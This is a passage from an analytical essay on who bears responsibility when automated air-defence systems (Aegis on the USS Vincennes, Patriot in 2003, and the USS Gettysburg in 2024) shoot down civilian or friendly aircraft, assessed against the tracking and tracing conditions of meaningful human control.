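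General Crist, the first to review the report, agreed with Fogarty about Rogers but not about the air-defence adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the adviser as Lieutenant Commander Lustig. Crist thought Lustig's last warning that the aircraft was diving might have decided Rogers to fire, and he sent Lustig a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his reports to the captain were accurate.

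Admiral Crowe, the next reviewer, opposed the letter, partly on procedural grounds. A non-punitive letter is private advice that stays out of an officer's record, and the publicity around the shootdown had made privacy impossible. He also disagreed with Crist about the facts. Crowe believed that the crew's errors, even taken together, had not been decisive, and there is little point in censuring a man for a mistake that made no difference. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on 19 August.

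Carlucci withdrew the letter and approved Fogarty's recommendation to leave the rules of engagement as they were. These decisions are odd on either view of the facts. If Crist was right, Lustig's failure to look at his panel contributed to 290 deaths. If Crowe was right that the errors made little difference, the fault probably lay in the rules.

Crowe placed the main blame on Iran. He argued that its actions were the "proximate cause" because its boats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into the middle of it. He also called the flight crew, who died in the shootdown, "significantly negligent" for failing to listen to the distress frequency and answer the warnings. Nobody else alleges negligence in the published findings on the three shootdowns.

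Crowe's evidence for this charge is thin. He wrote in the same review that the airliner probably did not know about the gun battle. The charge also conflicts with Fogarty's view of the pilot's workload and with the Navy's later admission that most of the warnings were unclear. The International Civil Aviation Organization's own fact-finding inquiry reported that the flight crew were properly qualified and that there was no sign that they were unfit to fly (ICAO, 1989). This does not settle whether they should have been listening, but it removes the simplest reason for doubting them.

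The US Navy normally holds a captain strictly accountable for what his crew does. Stars and Stripes (1988), the US military newspaper, reported that a wide range of naval officers sympathised with Rogers and would probably have acted as he had, but that many were uncomfortable, on principle, with absolving him of responsibility for his crew.

### Medals, compensation and a settlement

Rogers gave up command of the Vincennes in May 1989 and received the Legion of Merit, the second-highest American peacetime decoration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*, the award letter praised his "tactical skills and calm direction" in the fight with seven Iranian boats but did not mention the airliner. The Washington Post's *"Exceptionally meritorious conduct" by USS Vincennes officers* (1990) reported that Lustig received two commendation medals, one for his four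 years on the ship and the other for "heroic achievement" in the fight with the boats. Navy officials said the awards recognised the men's whole tours. That explanation fits Rogers's medal and the first of Lustig's, but Lustig's second medal was for one morning's fight.

The awards treat the gun battle and the missile launch as separate events. In 1988 Crowe had connected them in Rogers's defence, writing that the captain had every right to suspect that the aircraft was related to the boats. Fogarty had also found that the battle added significantly to the tension in the combat information centre. In August 1988 the battle therefore helped to excuse Rogers for shooting down the airliner, and nine months later it helped to earn him a medal.

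Rogers next led a group in San Diego that taught tactics to senior officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Capt. Rogers Begins Job Teaching Tactics* said the assignment seemed to underline the Navy's conclusion that he had made the right decision. By April 1990 Lustig was executive officer, the second-in-command, of another cruiser.

The US government also tried to separate compensation from blame. The Reagan administration proposed to pay the victims' families as a "humanitarian gesture" that would imply no American fault, but the proposal met widespread resistance in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says*. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress would be more likely to approve the money if the investigation showed that the mistake was American. Approval of the payment therefore depended partly on the question of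 blame that the administration was trying to keep separate.

Iran sued the United States over the shootdown at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled on the case. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per victim, but did not accept legal responsibility.

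Congress returned to the subject in a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 21 July 1992, published as *The July 3, 1988 attack by the Vincennes on an Iranian aircraft* (1993). In 1992 Crowe also admitted that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which weakened his earlier argument that Iran bore the principal responsibility. The Pentagon is not known to have revised its findings or punished anyone as a result.

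### Patriot: eight factors and one recommended reprimand

The RAF Board of Inquiry found that a Patriot missile was the immediate cause of the Tornado's loss, which was not in dispute. It did not name anyone responsible for the eight contributory factors, which the UK Ministry of Defence called "complex, many and various".

The Board's limited authority helps explain this restraint. Most of the factors concerned an American weapon with an American crew. In the published summary, the Board made recommendations on matters such as the Tornado's transponder and airspace planning, but none for changing Patriot. It also recommended sending its full report to two US boards and having British liaison officers at US Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

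Central Command's investigators concentrated on the crew's conduct and found no negligence. American Forces Press Service later reported that nobody had been charged or disciplined.

The findings on the F/A-18 are harder to reconcile. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". But the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says the investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, and that the published summary gave no details. An Army board had also recommended the tactical director's reprimand, which Hawley criticises. In the US Army a reprimand is an administrative measure, separate from a criminal charge, so all three statements may be true. The public record does not show whether the director received the reprimand.

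The undisclosed violation could change the verdict on the crews. Soldiers who skipped a check that commanders had ordered after the loss of the Tornado would be more at fault than soldiers who misunderstood an order under pressure.

The pilot's family waited more than 20 months for these findings, because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of them. The spokeswoman did not know what the review had concluded. The pilot's father, Dennis White, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, did not want anyone punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said.

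Of the American bodies that published findings, the Defense Science Board came closest to criticising the design of the weapon. It found the operating philosophy a poor match for the war, criticised the displays and software, and recommended giving operators more control. But it judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success overall, and its published summary does not attribute the poor match to any office, officer or company.

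### Where the two conditions point

The two conditions point to whoever meets the tracing condition or, if nobody does, to whoever had the authority to put such a person in place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not make the second claim, so the right-hand column of the table extends their theory.

| Event | Official cause | Person sanctioned | Tracking verdict | Tracing verdict | Office the two conditions point to |
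|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Eight unranked factors (RAF Board); a failed transponder (Central Command) | Nobody | Failed | Failed as a test of control, though some senior officers may be to blame | Senior Army leaders with authority over both Patriot's developers and its crews |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Two batteries and a command post mistook the jet for a missile | Nobody, as far as is known; an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director | Failed, probably against the director's own intention | Probably met by whoever ordered launchers onto standby, though perhaps not for radar interference | The commanders who ordered the standby arrangement |
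| Flight 655, 1988 | Crew errors under stress, and Iran's conduct | Nobody; Carlucci had the letter to Lustig withdrawn | Failed | Probably met by Rogers, though not for the IFF box | Rogers and his superiors in the Gulf; for the IFF box and displays, the Navy's Aegis programme |

The official findings and the two conditions both clear the crew that shot down the Tornado. Central Command ruled out discipline because the crew had followed the rules. Under the two conditions, the crew's obedience raises the question of whether the people responsible for the rules, the training and the software were to blame.

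The official blame and the verdict of the two conditions differ most on Rogers. Crowe wrote that, given what was in the captain's mind, "there was no other prudent or responsible course". He judged the decision by what Rogers believed, which is a sensible way to judge a man in the last minute before firing. That standard cannot settle whether the ship was under control, because Rogers's beliefs were wrong and his own control room held the evidence to correct them. It also does not cover his earlier choices to chase the boats and rearrange the air-defence team, which shaped those beliefs. In his published opinions, Fogarty described the surface engagement as effective and within the rules, but did not address whether Rogers had needed to go north.

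Once the search includes those choices, Crist's letter to Lustig should have gone to Rogers, one level up. Fogarty found that Lustig's several duties, including talking to headquarters by radio, had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently, and recommended taking the radio job away from that position. Rogers had set up the arrangement. The letter still had some basis, because Lustig could have glanced at the altitude.

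In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board similarly recommended action against the director for not stopping the missile after launch, although the commanders behind the standby arrangement were best placed to explain that "ready" could mean "fire". This criticism of the board holds only if Hawley's account of the order is right.

### Why the inquiries stopped where they did

According to *Machine Failing*, military boards of inquiry tend not to investigate how a system was designed because the operators who usually staff them want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Ding bases this on an interview with C.W. Johnson, who wrote a handbook on military accidents. Ding also counted references in the 153-page Vincennes report. It mentions Rogers more than 70 times, the operators' experience nearly 20 times, and the shortage of time or the complexity of the system nine times. It does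 not mention RCA.

The count somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the published version blanks out most of the crew's names but not Rogers's, and any account of a decision to fire will mention the man who made it many times. Fogarty also examined the equipment. He recommended that the Navy reconsider showing altitude on the large screens and look into making the IFF box follow the selected aircraft. These recommendations addressed what were probably the two most important design faults, but he did not ask who had decided to build the equipment that way.

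Fogarty's assignment made that question unlikely to come up. He was a staff director at Central Command, which was responsible for US operations in the Gulf, and its head, Crist, appointed him and reviewed his report. He had 25 days from appointment to signature, with one week of formal hearings. The four people he formally made parties to the investigation were Admiral Less, Rogers and two of the ship's officers. His subject was what happened before, during and immediately after the engagement, so an argument at RCA in the 1970s was far outside it.

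Fogarty relied for technical help on a team of the Navy's own Aegis specialists, led by the head of the Aegis programme office at a naval weapons centre. The team covered nine subjects, including the radar, the IFF equipment and a comparison of the tapes with what operators had said, but it did not cover how well the displays suited the people reading them.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed". Ding notes that such judgements rest on a narrow idea of failure, in which software fails only if it does not meet its stated requirements. By that standard, leaving out an indicator of climb or descent was not a failure if, as Jaffe's supervisor said, the Navy had never asked for one.

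Asking about negligence had a similar effect. According to the Los Angeles Times, Carlucci told reporters that the question was whether the mistakes were critical and whether they came from culpability or negligence. Investigators generally judge negligence against a crew's rules and training, so bad training makes it harder to fault the crew for following it. Unless somebody also judges the training, the inquiry ends without holding anyone responsible for a fatal mistake.

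The Defense Science Board's panel is a contrasting case that gives Ding's explanation some support. Only two of its ten members were retired generals, and most of the others came from laboratories, engineering companies or consultancies. The panel criticised the software and displays, which Central Command's published findings did not. But its assignment was to find lessons for Patriot's further development, so it would probably have looked at design whoever its members were.

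The short deadline, the narrow assignment and the habit of looking for negligence are enough to explain why nobody went back to RCA. A harsher explanation is that the Navy was protecting an expensive weapon. Time reported that senior officers had feared for weeks that the shootdown would discredit Aegis, until leaked findings put the blame on the sailors. This is hard to rule out, especially since the published report omitted the ship's entry into Iranian waters. But officers who mainly wanted to shield Aegis would be unlikely to have published recommendations to change its screens.

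### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a common result of accidents with automated systems. The human operator nearest to the failure takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system, and the technology's reputation survives. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The blame can be a punishment or an official explanation that makes the operator's error the cause.

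*Machine Failing* describes a naval accident that fits the idea well. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. American safety investigators found that the ship's touch-screen steering and thrust controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held no one accountable for how the controls had been developed.

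The Tornado shootdown does not fit the idea. The Patriot crew had very little control, as the idea requires, but both inquiries declined to blame them. Central Command did direct attention away from Patriot, but toward the Tornado's transponder rather than the soldiers. The RAF Board also implicated the technology by listing Patriot's classification criteria and firing doctrine among the causes.

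The F/A-18 case comes closer. The tactical director is the only person in the Patriot cases for whom an official body is known to have recommended a sanction, and the alleged fault lay in the few seconds after launch, when the director had the least control. The fit is imperfect because the director gave the order that started the launch, and because the Army's inquiry also criticised training that relied on "rote drills". Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, but he told the officer who had led the inquiry that research supported its findings.

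The official explanation blamed the Vincennes crew, but their careers did not suffer for it. Fogarty called the performance of Aegis "excellent" and attributed the mistakes largely to stress and distorted perception, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. He and his superiors then excused the crew because of the stress. They thus neither faulted Aegis nor held the crew accountable, which leaves less accountability than a moral crumple zone, where somebody at least takes the blame.

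Captain Rezaian is the closest match in the Vincennes case to Elish's operator. He had no control over the American ship and probably did not know that it was warning him, yet Crowe attributed significant negligence to his aircraft. The resemblance is loose, because Elish writes about people who operate a system, not its victims. But in both cases blame shifts from the system to someone who could do little about it.

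The most likely reason most of these operators fared better than the officers of the McCain is that they were in combat. Crowe argued that commanding officers in battle need some latitude because they have to act on uncertain evidence. A service may also fear that punishing one mistaken shot will make the next crew hesitate when the threat is real, as it was for the Stark. Neither argument applies to the people who designed, bought or tested the weapon, since they made their decisions in peacetime and had years to reconsider them. These inquiries did not ask them to account for those decisions.

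### Whether a design standard can judge an inquiry

A defender of the inquiries could reply that the comparison is unfair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out a standard for designing and using weapons, not a method for assigning blame after a death. An inquiry investigates whether somebody broke a duty. A system can fail both conditions even if nobody did anything wrong, and a person who satisfies the tracing condition may be blameless.

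Most of this is right, and it limits what the table can support. Rogers's name in the tracing column means that others could fairly ask him to answer for the shootdown, and he may have had a good answer. The last column lists offices that an inquiry should have questioned. Finding any of them guilty would take evidence about what particular people knew and decided, and most of that evidence isn't public.

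But the standard is not entirely separate from blame, because meaningful human control is, by definition, the kind of control that lets humans be fairly held responsible. So the conditions can show that some blame would be unfair, even if they cannot measure how much is due. Suppose nobody had told the tactical director that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the interceptor's flight really did last only about four seconds. It would then be unfair to reprimand the director for not stopping the interceptor, even if the director had formal authority to do so.

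RCA's managers in the 1970s and the Army's trainers in the 1990s could not have followed a theory that appeared in 2018, so it would be wrong to fault them for that. The theory can still be used to judge the system, just as an engineer can call an old bridge unsafe without blaming its builders. The people should be judged by the duties they had at the time, some of which were demanding. By 2003 the Army had to keep its air-defence weapons under "positive human control", and the Navy held captains accountable for their crews long before 1988.

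Keeping blame out of an accident inquiry also has a practical benefit, because witnesses speak more freely if they do not fear punishment. The RAF Board credited the accuracy of its account to the US Army's cooperation. It would probably have learned less if it had threatened American soldiers with blame.

However, an inquiry can spare individuals and still report which office made which decision. Fogarty did this for the ship's crew. He traced the false reports to particular watch positions and recommended no punishment for anyone, and the published text leaves out the names. He could have treated the offices that specified, bought and tested Aegis in the same way.

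## Other explanations of the same accidents

The official inquiries mostly examined what the crews did. Researchers who later studied the shootdowns looked at earlier causes, as the two conditions require, but they disagree about who is responsible for the deaths. Some say it is the organisation that used the weapon, and others say it is the people who bought and designed it. Still others think nobody could have prevented every accident of this kind.

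### Accidents that nobody can design out

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow published a theory of "normal accidents", which come from the structure of a technology and can happen without unusual carelessness. He thought they were unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in.

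*Machine Failing* explains that these features call for opposite remedies. Tight coupling requires firm central control because small mishaps spread fast, but in a complex system only people on the spot may understand the problem, so they need the authority to act. Patriot had both features. The crew that shot down the Tornado had authority to fire but could see too little of the sky to use it well. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force took that authority back, and Hawley thinks this often left too little time to engage a ballistic missile.

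Scharre and Hawley both apply Perrow's theory to the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley places Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where the machine can do most of the work but still needs a person at critical moments, and that person is badly prepared to step in. Testing cannot remove the problem. Bode and Watts note that Patriot's software has more than 3.5 million lines, and that nobody can test such a system in every situation it might meet. The radars of 60 batteries alone form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. Most pairs were too far apart to interfere, but testing a single battery would not have checked any of them.

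On Perrow's theory, blaming the operator is a mistake. But someone can still be responsible, because someone decided that the weapon's benefits outweighed its accidents. A commander who accepts the theory knows that Patriot will sometimes shoot down a friendly aircraft, which is part of the knowledge that the tracing condition requires.

Normal accident theory calls some accidents unavoidable but doesn't specify how often they will happen. Patriot made two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties. A system that made two in 41 million would also have normal accidents, but the tracking condition distinguishes the two systems because it requires a weapon to be reliable enough for its purpose. The theory also fits the Tornado shootdown poorly, since the Army's own tests had shown the fault. Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents but also says that specialists can predict the kinds of errors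 involved. These views are consistent only if "normal" means bound to happen eventually, not unforeseeable.

Perrow's theory does show how a precaution becomes one more part that can interact with the others, which an analysis using only the two conditions could easily miss. Before the loss of the Tornado, a battalion's tactical director had to know which mode the batteries were in. Under the standby rule, the director also had to know that readying a launcher would have a different effect in each mode. Commanders added the rule to make the system respond better to the facts, but on 2 April it helped turn a false alarm into a launch.

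### Organisations that rarely fail

High-reliability theory began as an answer to Perrow. Its supporters point to organisations that run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. People in these organisations stay wary when things are going well, study small failures, and let whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

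Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had not met this standard in 2003 and still did not. Under the theory, responsibility therefore lies with the Army, which decided how to train its crews and whom to put at the consoles. Alpha Battery's officers acted largely in line with the theory when they checked the flight data despite an order to launch.

But the comparison unfairly favours the model organisations. *Machine Failing* points out that many of the studies looked at operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. A carrier can usually send a landing aircraft round again, but a Patriot battery that waits for more information may lose its radar if the missile is real.

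Letting experienced people depart from procedure can also go wrong. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain got used to running the ship's steering in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the system's automated functions. Two other captains had advised him to do so. The backup mode removed built-in safeguards, and the ship was using it before the 2017 collision. On the Vincennes, the air-defence adviser trusted colleagues he considered reliable over the panel in front of him, which is also a kind of deference to expertise. Alpha Battery's decision was better because its officers compared the report with the data.

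The tracing condition requires only that somebody understands the system and can answer for it. High-reliability theory adds that an organisation needs some way to preserve that understanding as people leave. In 1984 the Army had people who knew that Patriot should not run in automatic mode against aircraft. By 2003 most of its soldiers and officials would have changed jobs, and the warning had lost its force. However, the theory asks everyone to share the duty of staying wary, which may leave nobody in particular to answer for a lapse.

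### Faults that arrive with the software

In *Machine Failing*, Ding objects that both theories begin their analysis too late, after the armed forces have received the weapon. He argues that accidents become more likely when operators can comment only near the end of development. Designers then build confusing displays, miss dangers that users would have noticed, and cannot afford to fix problems found in testing. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

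He would therefore hold contractors and procurement officials responsible as well as the forces that used the weapons. Aegis's lack of a climb-or-descent indicator and Patriot's uncorrected labels are good evidence for this view, because people knew about both problems and neither required an unusual coincidence.

Ding cites the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when American forces flew out more than 120,000 people, as evidence that another method works better. The Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit, which builds programs in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

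Ding's comparison cannot show how much safer Patriot would have been if it had been built in short cycles. All three accident cases involved sequential development and the success involved frequent revision, but the success was a scheduling program, not a weapon. Planners notice at once when such a program stops loading, whereas Patriot's fault could stay hidden until a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder flew the wrong path.

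Ding's account also leaves out decisions that commanders, not Raytheon, made after the Army had the weapon, such as sending a battery into Kuwait without its communications equipment and ordering launchers onto standby. The tracking and tracing conditions cover these decisions as well as the design. But unlike the tracing condition alone, Ding's account explains why the people who understood the faults so often worked in a different organisation from the people who had to answer for them.

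### When thin control becomes normal

Bode and Watts focus more on what armed forces came to accept as adequate control than on why each accident happened. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied several shootdowns, including those by Patriot and the Vincennes. They found that upgrades had gradually moved tasks to the computer, until operators usually had very little to do but faced an impossibly hard job when something went wrong. For several short-range systems in automatic mode, the reported time from detection to firing is about six seconds.

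In their view, repeated practice of this kind creates an unspoken norm of what is appropriate while diplomats are still debating what meaningful human control should require. Calling an accident "human error" protects that norm by drawing attention away from how the machine shaped the decision. Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the states that build and use these systems.

They support the argument with a 1987 US law that forbids lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision", and note that nobody ever defined those words for Patriot. The law fits Patriot poorly, because the text Hawley quotes concerns strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, while Patriot engages short-range missiles near the end of theirs. But Hawley says a similar requirement applied to Patriot in practice, so the Army's own habits largely settled what it meant, which supports their wider case.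 Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a current American requirement for a human in the loop, but no such requirement exists.

The evidence that states have accepted weak human control is more mixed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force demanded specific permission for every Patriot launch, so it did not tolerate a weak human role. Bode and Watts mention changes of this kind but regard them as tactical, because no state reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. They may be right, but a state's failure to reconsider is weak evidence that it approves. A government may keep a system it dislikes because its enemies have fast missiles.

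Bode and Watts set three requirements for the person who uses the weapon. That person must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. They consider control at the moment of use decisive and argue that earlier control in research and development cannot replace it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because their theory allows designers and commanders to control a weapon from a distance.

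An operator with six seconds to respond to a ballistic missile cannot deliberate, so Bode and Watts would call the control meaningless. But if nothing except ballistic missiles flies in the area, an automatic launch may still respond to the right reasons, and a commander who set it up with that in mind can answer for it. The same launch fails the tracking condition in a sky with 41,000 friendly sorties. The tracking and tracing conditions handle these cases better than Bode and Watts's account does, but they test one system at a time, so they cannot show a standard weakening gradually over 20 years.

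### Certifying the weapon instead of each shot

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, draws a different lesson from human weakness in battle. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls meaningful human control "illusory" and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Separately, the weapon's makers and the armed forces would have to prove that it identifies and engages such targets better than people do.

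One of Cummings's examples is another friendly-fire accident, in which American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors. Cummings doubts that asking people to decide under such pressure should be called control.

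Her proposal concerns offensive weapons, and in 2019 she did not think any computer could recognise moving targets reliably enough. She mentions Patriot only as an automated defence that exists because people react too slowly. Her test, "better than people", would be too easy to pass in Patriot's case. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw only a symbol, and almost any software would do better than a person with nothing else to go on. The fair comparison is with a person who has a data link and a few more seconds, or with holding fire.

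Proving that a new system is safer would also take a lot of testing. Suppose testers had to show that it makes fewer mistakes than Patriot's crews and software together made in 2003, which was 49 per million sorties. By the same statistical rule that gave 1.4 million sorties for the 1% standard, they would need about 61,500 sorties without a mistake, one and a half times the total for the war. They could simulate most of these sorties, but the simulations would include only the dangers they had thought of. Aegis had passed trials in which the crew knew roughly when and from where the attack would come.

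Even so, certification would help with tracing. Whoever signs the certificate has to read the results and knows that others may hold them responsible for signing. Cummings would also end the protection that shields American weapon makers from liability for battlefield accidents. This would give a company like RCA a reason to care about a fault its customer had not asked it to fix, but it would also give the company a reason to keep engineers' warnings out of writing.

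Recent American proposals use certification at different points. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats brittle software as a design problem, not an operator problem. It calls for certification before the government awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Patriot shootdowns support that diagnosis, but certifying before the contract may be too early. Hawley writes that specialists in human performance are better at finding such faults once a prototype exists, so an earlier certificate could miss the faults that killed people in 2003. Deveraux (2026), in a US military monograph, makes certification one of four supports for the use of autonomous weapons, alongside authority, restrictions and accountability.

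DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, sees no need in *The End of the Loop* to choose between certification and control. DiNapoli wants meaningful human control at several stages, including development, and would stop describing systems by whether a human is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. The F/A-18 case illustrates this. The tactical director was in the loop if the loop includes the order to ready the launchers, but only on it if the loop covers just the launch that followed.

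### When a commander counts as a moral agent

Hew starts with commanders, and his test requires them to understand their information and be able to check it. Under this test, someone who only follows rules for handling symbols is no more a moral agent than a thermostat.

He first suspected that the Vincennes had reduced its whole command team to this condition, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe another person's mind to confirm it. His final, narrower claim is that people turn meaning into symbols to pass it on, and somebody else may fail to turn them back into the right meaning, as when an operator looked up 4474 for Captain Rogers.

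Hew does not discuss Patriot, but his test suits the F/A-18 case well. He requires commanders to be able to check their outputs as well as their inputs, so that an order truthfully represents what will follow from it. The tactical director's order meant "prepare", but the batteries were in automatic mode and it caused a launch. If the director had no way to see which mode the batteries were in, then by Hew's test the director was not a moral agent in firing. If a display showed the mode and the director did not look, the director bears some responsibility. The public accounts do not settle which was true.

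The soldiers who fired on the Tornado understood what a missile symbol meant but had no working means of checking whether it was correct, so they pass only half of the test.

Hew's test can only show that someone is not responsible. The tracing condition extends the search for who is responsible, since a designer or general may satisfy it when the person giving the order does not. Hew adds a precise account of what a display must let people check. He also recommends that ethicists set up a way to track the moral implications of design choices, which might have drawn attention to the risk of letting Aegis reuse a track number without warning.

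### Whether a responsibility gap is a fault or a fact

The false missile on 2 April 2003 and the reused track number on the Vincennes best support the view that no one can foresee some accidents. *Machine Failing* concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better than the other Patriot incidents do, and that developers would have had trouble finding the interference between radars. It also quotes a description of the reused number as a "freak occurrence", but rejects that description.

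| | The F/A-18, if interference between radars caused the false alarm | The reused number 4474 |
|---|---|---|
| What had to coincide | Two radars close together in the same mode, an aircraft at the right height, and an order to ready launchers while batteries were in automatic mode | Two ships numbering one aircraft, a second aircraft receiving the old number and descending, and a captain asking for that number |
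| What people already knew | Patriot could show a missile where there was only an aircraft, and a ready launcher fires in automatic mode | Reusing a label can send people to the wrong object |
| The smallest test that might have shown it | Two batteries and one aircraft | Two ships, two aircraft and an operator with an old number |

Each full coincidence was very unlikely, and no one could have predicted it in detail, but a designer does not need to. If, for example, one reused number in 10,000 misled somebody, and a fleet reused 100 numbers a day, it would happen about once every 100 days across the fleet, even if it was rare for any one crew. An alert whenever Aegis changed an aircraft's number would have dealt with all such cases.

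Responsibility for the radar interference is harder to assign. Postol explained the interference with simple physics, but only after the war, when he knew that something had gone wrong. A test with two batteries might have needed many flights to reveal it, since the false missile appears only at certain heights and distances. Quite possibly, nobody in the Army or at Raytheon understood the effect in 2003, and nobody was negligent in failing to find it. If so, there would be a real responsibility gap for this cause.

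Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the tracing condition as a requirement for systems. By that standard, a weapon whose behaviour nobody understands is defective even if nobody did wrong, and the right response is to limit where and how commanders use it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* similarly argues that unpredictability need not rule out a weapon if users restrict it enough.

Critics can fairly object that this makes somebody answerable for everything, so the tracing condition has to require knowledge specific enough to act on. Any commander who sends a complicated weapon to war knows that something may go wrong, and if that were enough, every weapon would meet the condition. By 2 April the commanders had such specific knowledge, because they knew Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and a second source of information would have guarded against a false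 alarm whatever its cause. They did not need to understand the interference to require that second source, or to make sure the tactical director knew what "ready" would do.

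## What was repaired, and later shootdowns

The armed forces changed their equipment, training and orders after these shootdowns. A repair can restore the tracking condition by getting a missing fact to the people who decide whether to fire. It can restore the tracing condition by ensuring that someone who expects to be held responsible for the weapon knows how it can fail. An extra approval before launch does not restore either condition by itself, because the approver may know no more than the crew.

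### Permission from the Air Force

After the loss of the F/A-18, Patriot could fire only with Air Force approval. The value of such a rule depends on what the approver can see. If three approvers in a row saw only a missile symbol and each refused one request in ten, together they would block about 27% of shots at false alarms and about 27% of shots at real missiles, because they could not tell the two apart. Air Force controllers can do better because they know which aircraft are due home.

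The rule might well have saved the Tornado, which was following a published approach to a coalition base. It might have done less for the F/A-18, because if radar interference had created a ghost, the missile symbol was some distance from the jet, and a controller checking that spot for friendly aircraft could have found none.

The rule slowed Patriot's response to real missiles, and Hawley thought it in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and Hawley adds that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. The absence of a third friendly-fire shootdown by Patriot in 2003 is therefore no evidence that the rule worked.

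For tracing, the rule added someone who would have to answer for each shot, but it did not require that person to know how Patriot's software mislabels aircraft. An approver who accepts a battery's report without questioning it does little more than delay the shot.

### Crews who learned to question the label

Hawley suggests that the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught trainees how to query the system about its classification of an object. Such training would have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado a reason to suspect a false alarm.

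But in 2017 he reported that the training was not much longer than before, that most of the changes were additions to the old curriculum, and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. During operational tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, especially when a test departed from its script.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, partly supports him. Its fiscal year 2016 review, *Patriot*, covers a software upgrade meant to identify friendly aircraft better, reduce false radar tracks and improve Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode that succeeded Mode 4. In ground tests, Patriot sometimes misclassified targets or chose the wrong type of interceptor. The upgraded IFF sent too many queries and seemed to work worse than the previous version. The Army changed the software and planned to check the correction in the next round of tests.

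These results are weaker evidence than they look, because developers run such tests to find faults before soldiers get the software, most of the targets on the ground were simulated, and DOT&E does not report that Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile.

The design of the tests is more worrying. Patriot hit all nine targets in that year's flight tests, but it was supposed to shoot all nine. DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with many types of aircraft, and to launch targets without announcing the time. Twenty-eight years earlier, the General Accounting Office had criticised the Navy's Aegis trials for forewarning crews. DOT&E also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the software had mistaken the Tornado for. The Army had put off its planned test until 2021 because it had no suitable target.

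DOT&E had found the training inadequate for complex engagements in tests of three successive versions of the software. This matters for tracing because whoever sent Patriot to war after 2016 was plainly in a position to understand the danger. Before 2003, a general could say that the warnings had not reached him, but by 2016 Patriot's errors were public and DOT&E had repeatedly criticised the training.

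### The Navy after the Vincennes

The Vincennes inquiry had suggested changes to the ship's screens and IFF box. In 1990 the Navy also began a psychology research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied how teams in a combat information centre judge an approaching aircraft when the evidence is ambiguous and time is short. Its researchers developed displays that showed how an aircraft had been moving, and training in which team members practised passing on information before anyone asked for it.

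This was a good response to what had gone wrong on the Vincennes, and it helped meet the tracking condition. It did little for tracing because it focused on the console operators, who could not have known about the fault in the IFF box unless the people who built or bought it had told them.

### The Gettysburg, December 2024

The USS Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. In the early hours of 22 December 2024 it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. Everyone aboard the two jets survived. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

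The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group but had spent little time with it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut the group's planned ten days of joint training at sea to two. The cruiser spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who were attacking ships in the Red Sea, and its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return.

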